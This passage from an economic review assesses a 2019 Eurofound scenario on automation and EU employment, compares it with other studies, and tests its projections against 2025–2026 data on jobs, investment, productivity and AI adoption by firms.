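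The table is more useful for checking the effect of shorter hours. If work-sharing were their only benefit, the loss for teachers would shrink from 6.3% to 1.4%, close to the 1.2% in the model. Plant operators would lose 27.1% with work-sharing alone, compared with 26.8% in the model. The difference is larger for sales workers, who would lose 9.6% with work-sharing alone but lose 8.5% in the model, which is consistent with households spending more in shops.

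Fouarge, McGovern and colleagues (2020), in *Scenarios for the Impact of Automation on Work in Europe*, used the same baseline of 243 million jobs but assigned an automation risk directly to each occupation, based on OECD data. They combined three levels of risk with three dates for full adoption (2035, 2055 and 2075), and ran each combination with and without a rule that firms could automate a job only when its holder left. Across these scenarios, between 5% and 44% of EU jobs disappeared by 2030.

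The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how quickly firms would adopt the technology. With medium risk and no employment protection, the projected loss was 31% if full adoption came by 2035 and 14% if by 2055. Eurofound's projected direct losses of 12.6% and 17.2% are in the lower half of the range.

In three further runs, Fouarge and colleagues let firms automate well-paid occupations sooner, because replacing those workers saves more money. Even with cautious assumptions, about 15% of jobs disappeared among machine operators and in elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring. The results for managers and professionals varied much more. These runs are a better way to compare occupations, but all the figures are gross losses because the model created no new jobs, so they cannot replace Eurofound's estimate of the total effect.

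Lewney and colleagues also make an error in describing the occupational results. They list science and engineering associate professionals, the technicians in the table above, among the few groups with significant growth. Their own figures show this group losing jobs between 2018 and 2030 in all three cases. The losses range from about 0.7 million in the high-cost case to 1.5 million in the low-cost case. They may have meant science and engineering professionals, such as engineers, who gain 201,000 jobs in the high-cost case, although that group shrinks in the low-cost case.

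The report also has no analysis of the "wage and tasks structure" of employment, although the abstract on Eurofound's publication page presents it as a study of that structure. *Energy scenario* includes such an analysis, for which Eurofound ranked every combination of occupation and sector by pay, divided the ranking into five groups and counted the new jobs in each. Most were at the bottom and in the middle. A similar count for automation would have shown whether low-paid or well-paid workers lost more jobs, which the projected shift from wages to profits does not reveal. With occupational shares fixed, however, the count would have spread each sector's losses across managers and machine operators alike.

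## The policy conclusions of 2019 and the evidence since

Lewney and colleagues drew four conclusions for policymakers, some of which their model supports much better than others. Markets should be competitive, so that firms pass their savings on to consumers. Europe should be good at making automation equipment and software, so that orders for them create jobs there. Regulation might soften the shift from wages to profits. Workers whose jobs are at risk should have retraining and other help in finding work.

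### What the four conclusions rest on

Stronger competition is meant to lower prices and so return to households part of what they lose in wages. The reasoning is sound, but Lewney and colleagues ran no case with stronger or weaker competition, so the scenario can't be used to estimate how many jobs competition would save. In the shorter-hours case, prices fall less than in the low-cost case but households spend more, which suggests that lower prices are the less effective way to support spending. Price cuts and higher hourly pay also draw on the same cost savings, so a government can't have both in full.

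The conclusion about equipment follows from the size of the investment. In the high-cost case, European firms spend €3.8 trillion on automation by 2030, and firms in the rest of the world spend €20.4 trillion. European machine builders therefore have a potential export market more than five times as large as their home market. Earlier waves of automation began in Europe and the United States, but this one happens in most of the world at once, so machine builders in other regions will compete for the same orders. Lewney and colleagues did not vary Europe's share of those orders. A larger share would mainly move jobs to Europe from other regions and add few to the world total.

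The evidence for regulation comes from the shorter-hours case. Lewney and colleagues called it "a matter of political judgement" whether regulation could cut hours this much without cutting pay. Their case requires every country to pass the same rule for every sector, which the EU has no power to arrange. It saves jobs mostly by sharing out the remaining work, so it is better evidence for work-sharing than for redistribution in general. Higher taxes on profits, employee shareholdings or more generous benefits would also move income towards households, but the model includes none of them.

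The recommendation to retrain workers is not based on a model result, because workers in E3ME move between jobs without difficulty. Lewney and colleagues drew it from the experience of past restructuring. The advice seems sound, but retraining can solve only part of the problem. The high-cost case ends with 24 million fewer jobs than the baseline, and although a course can help a former packer fill a vacancy at a software company, it does not increase demand for the company's products.

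### How Eurofound presented the scenario

Eurofound's blog post *The future of manufacturing* (2019) summed up the whole programme for a general audience the day before the scenario came out. It said that only higher tariffs looked likely to cost the EU jobs, that the "doom merchants" had overstated the threat from automation, and that people's concerns about the new technologies "should be assuaged".

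Storrie was more careful in the programme's final report, but he also gave the scenario little prominence. His key findings included employment figures for the climate and tariff scenarios but not for automation. He gave the 10% and 16% figures only in the chapter on technology, under a heading that described the scenario as "speculative". In a later chapter, he described mass job loss as "rather unlikely".

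His main reasons were the historical record and weak productivity growth, in western Europe as well as in American factories. Western European labour productivity rose by 4.76% a year in 1950–1970 but by only 0.55% a year in 2006–2016. Some economists suspected that the statistics missed improvements in product quality, but Storrie cited two studies that found this could not explain the slowdown. In the scenario, automation raises output per job by 20–25% by 2030. At 0.55% a year, the same increase would take 33–41 years.

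There is a good case for playing down the 10% figure. Lewney and colleagues worked out the effects of a large wave of automation but did not estimate how likely it was, and most of the 10% was an assumption. Readers who saw the figure in a list of key findings would probably take it for a forecast.

However, the other two scenarios were also what-ifs, and Storrie put their results in his key findings. More importantly, the one result that Lewney and colleagues considered "reasonably credible" was that the rest of the economy would offset little of the job loss by 2030. That result describes what would happen if the wave of automation came, so it is no less important because the wave is unlikely. It also weakens the appeal to history, at least over twelve years, since it suggests that people who lose their jobs could wait a long time for new ones.

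Storrie reported this result in both the technology chapter and his conclusions, but Eurofound left it out of the blog. Eurofound also claimed in the blog that Europe would create more jobs by leading the adoption of new technologies. The scenario can't support that claim, because in it every region automates at the same time.

Six days after the blog, the Brussels news service Agence Europe picked out the opposite message. Its article *Eurofound sounds alarm about job destruction caused by automation* (2019) called the scenario "rather gloomy" and quoted the finding about the small offset.

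### Where the scenario should be by now

A comparison with current figures has to leave out the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. The UK had about 32 million people in work in 2018, so excluding them lowers the starting point from 231 million jobs to about 199 million. If the British share of jobs stays the same, the remaining 27 countries would have about 209 million jobs in 2030 in the baseline, 189 million in the high-cost case and 176 million in the low-cost case.

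The EU had 221.4 million people in work in the second quarter of 2026, already well above the baseline figure for 2030, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% and employment up by 0.1%* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from different ways of counting jobs, so growth rates are a safer guide. Employment rose by 0.4% in the year to mid-2026, the same as the average annual rate in the baseline. In the scenario's high-cost case, employment falls by an average of 0.4% a year between 2018 and 2030, and in the low-cost case by 1.0%.

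But those averages are misleading this early, because so much of the investment comes at the end. Lewney and colleagues did not publish yearly figures. A rough path for the high-cost case is possible if automation investment, as a share of GDP, grows at the same rate every year:

- To average 2.1% of GDP and reach 7.3% in 2030, it has to rise from about 0.2% in 2018 to about 2.2% in 2026.
- The price per job falls by 5% a year, so a euro spent later replaces more workers.
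- By the end of 2026, machines have replaced about 3% of jobs, less than a quarter of the final 12.6%.
- In 2026 alone, they replace about 0.9% of jobs.

The same method gives job losses of about 4% by the end of 2026 in the low-cost case, including 1.2% in that year. Most of the losses would therefore still be to come, and the growth in employment since 2018 does not rule them out.

Still, 2026 should look different from what Eurostat found, because losses on this scale would turn the baseline's growth of 0.4% into a slight fall even after the offset. If employment is now where the baseline had it, it would have to fall by about 2% a year for four years to reach the high-cost result, and by about 4% a year to reach the low-cost one. The low-cost rate, which applies to the whole economy, is close to the 3.7% fall in manufacturing employment between September 2019 and September 2020, when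 the pandemic closed factories.

The investment figures don't show a boom either. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, fixed investment grew by 3.0% and added 0.6 percentage points to EU growth, which implies it was about a fifth of GDP, as it was in 2005–2017. On the rough path above, automation would have raised that share by only two percentage points, and rounding could hide much of the difference. The growth rate is a better test. On that path, automation alone should be adding nearly 3% to total investment in 2026, but total investment grew by only 0.7% in the year to the first quarter and 2.3% in the year to the second. This is not conclusive, because the total includes construction, and weak spending on houses and roads could mask heavier spending on machines.

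The productivity evidence is harder to dismiss. EU GDP grew by 1.4% in the year to mid-2026 and employment by 0.4%, so output per worker rose by about 1%. Output per hour rose by only about 0.6%, because people worked longer hours. In the high-cost case, automation alone would by now add a little over 1% a year to output per job, on top of any baseline growth. One year's figures can mislead, but Storrie's argument from weak productivity has held up reasonably well.

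In a study for the EU-funded TECHNEQUALITY project, Fouarge and colleagues estimated gross job losses of 5% to 44%, depending mainly on the speed of adoption. The 2026 figures fit the scenarios with slower adoption much better than those with faster adoption.

The wage share is a less useful test for now. Prices rose faster than pay in 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 average real wages were still slightly below their 2019 level. A shift from wages to profits in those years could have come from energy prices, so it would be weak evidence of automation.

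### Factory jobs

Manufacturing is the one area where the data somewhat resemble the scenario. The EU had 29.86 million manufacturing jobs in December 2025, 2.2% fewer than at the peak in September 2019, according to Trading Economics' *European Union*, which republishes Eurostat data. On the rough path, the high-cost case would have manufacturing employment about 3% below its baseline by then. The first figure is a change over time and the second is a gap from a projection, but they are close enough that the size of the fall can't show whether the scenario is happening.

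The pattern of losses suggests causes other than automation. German manufacturing lost 177,000 jobs in 2025, or nearly 3%, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Employment in the manufacturing sector fell by 177,000* (2026). Growth in other sectors offset less than half of the loss. Carmaking, the metal industry and mechanical engineering contributed heavily to the fall. Mechanical engineering firms build machines, so their orders should grow every year in an automation boom. They might be losing those orders to foreign competitors, which Lewney and colleagues' advice on equipment was meant to prevent, but a general shortage of orders seems at least as likely.

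An earlier count by the European Trade Union Institute, described in Equal Times' *EU loses almost a million*, found 853,000 fewer manufacturing jobs than in the third quarter of 2019. Poland had lost 278,000 and Romania 144,000, both more than Germany. Machines save an employer less where wages are low, so it would be surprising if automation were the main cause in those two countries. The analysis attributed the losses to a lack of support for European industry. Trade unions have an interest in that explanation, but it is at least consistent with where the losses occurred.

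If more Europeans lose their jobs over the next year or two, the cause will be just as hard to identify. The European Commission's *Spring 2026 Economic Forecast* (2026) reports an end to the long decline in unemployment as energy prices surge and domestic demand weakens. Under those conditions, a rise in unemployment would be evidence for the scenario only if productivity also rose.

### AI and office work

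AI has spread faster than any other technology since 2019, but the scenario barely distinguished it from other software. In 2021, 7.7% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI. By 2025, the share was 20%, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The 2025 average is probably well out of date. In Finland, the share rose by 17 percentage points in a year to 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

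These surveys count firms, so a company where one person translates emails with AI counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. They also leave out conventional robots. A Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized firms gives some idea of how extensively firms use these tools. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% already used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers assign tasks, plan shifts or monitor performance). Most of these users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions.

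How firms use AI matters more for the scenario than how many use it. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language. In the Eurobarometer survey, 47% of users applied the tools to customer service, more than to any other purpose, and 30% to logistics, planning and scheduling. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing and ICT services used AI.

This nearly reverses the scenario's ranking, in which factory workers and drivers suffer most. Of the five occupational groups that still grow in the low-cost case, three work largely with words or code. Customer services clerks, such as call-centre staff and receptionists, gain 341,000 jobs. Legal, social and cultural professionals, who include lawyers, journalists and translators, gain 198,000, and ICT professionals gain 51,000. These groups do well partly because of their sectors and partly because the technical estimates date from 2017,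 when software could do much less of their work.

Greater exposure to AI need not reduce employment. If AI lets call centre staff handle twice as many queries, the centre can halve its staff, cut waiting times or take on new clients. EU employment figures don't show which is happening, because a fall among translators or programmers would be too small to notice in a total of 221 million.

The link between AI and productivity also remains uncertain. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI use was associated with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Her method removes differences that stay constant over time, such as a country's long-standing advantages, but it can't rule out that businesses that were already improving adopted AI sooner.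 Higher output per worker could also mean either that output rose or that the number of workers fell.

AI also weakens the reasoning behind the scenario's limit on job losses. Lewney and colleagues capped automation because machines at €103,060 per job would take up too much of GDP. If an AI subscription costing €3,000 a year could replace one office worker, then replacing 30.8 million workers, the direct loss in the high-cost case, would cost €92 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the EU's average annual GDP in the scenario. The investment ceiling would then no longer limit job losses. The orders that create new jobs would also be much smaller, the same problem as in the low-cost case.

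The subscription price is invented, and it leaves out most of what a firm has to do before it can manage with fewer people. Staff have to learn the software, someone has to check its output, and the remaining jobs need reorganising. The businesses in the Eurobarometer survey named high costs and a shortage of skills as the obstacles to wider use.
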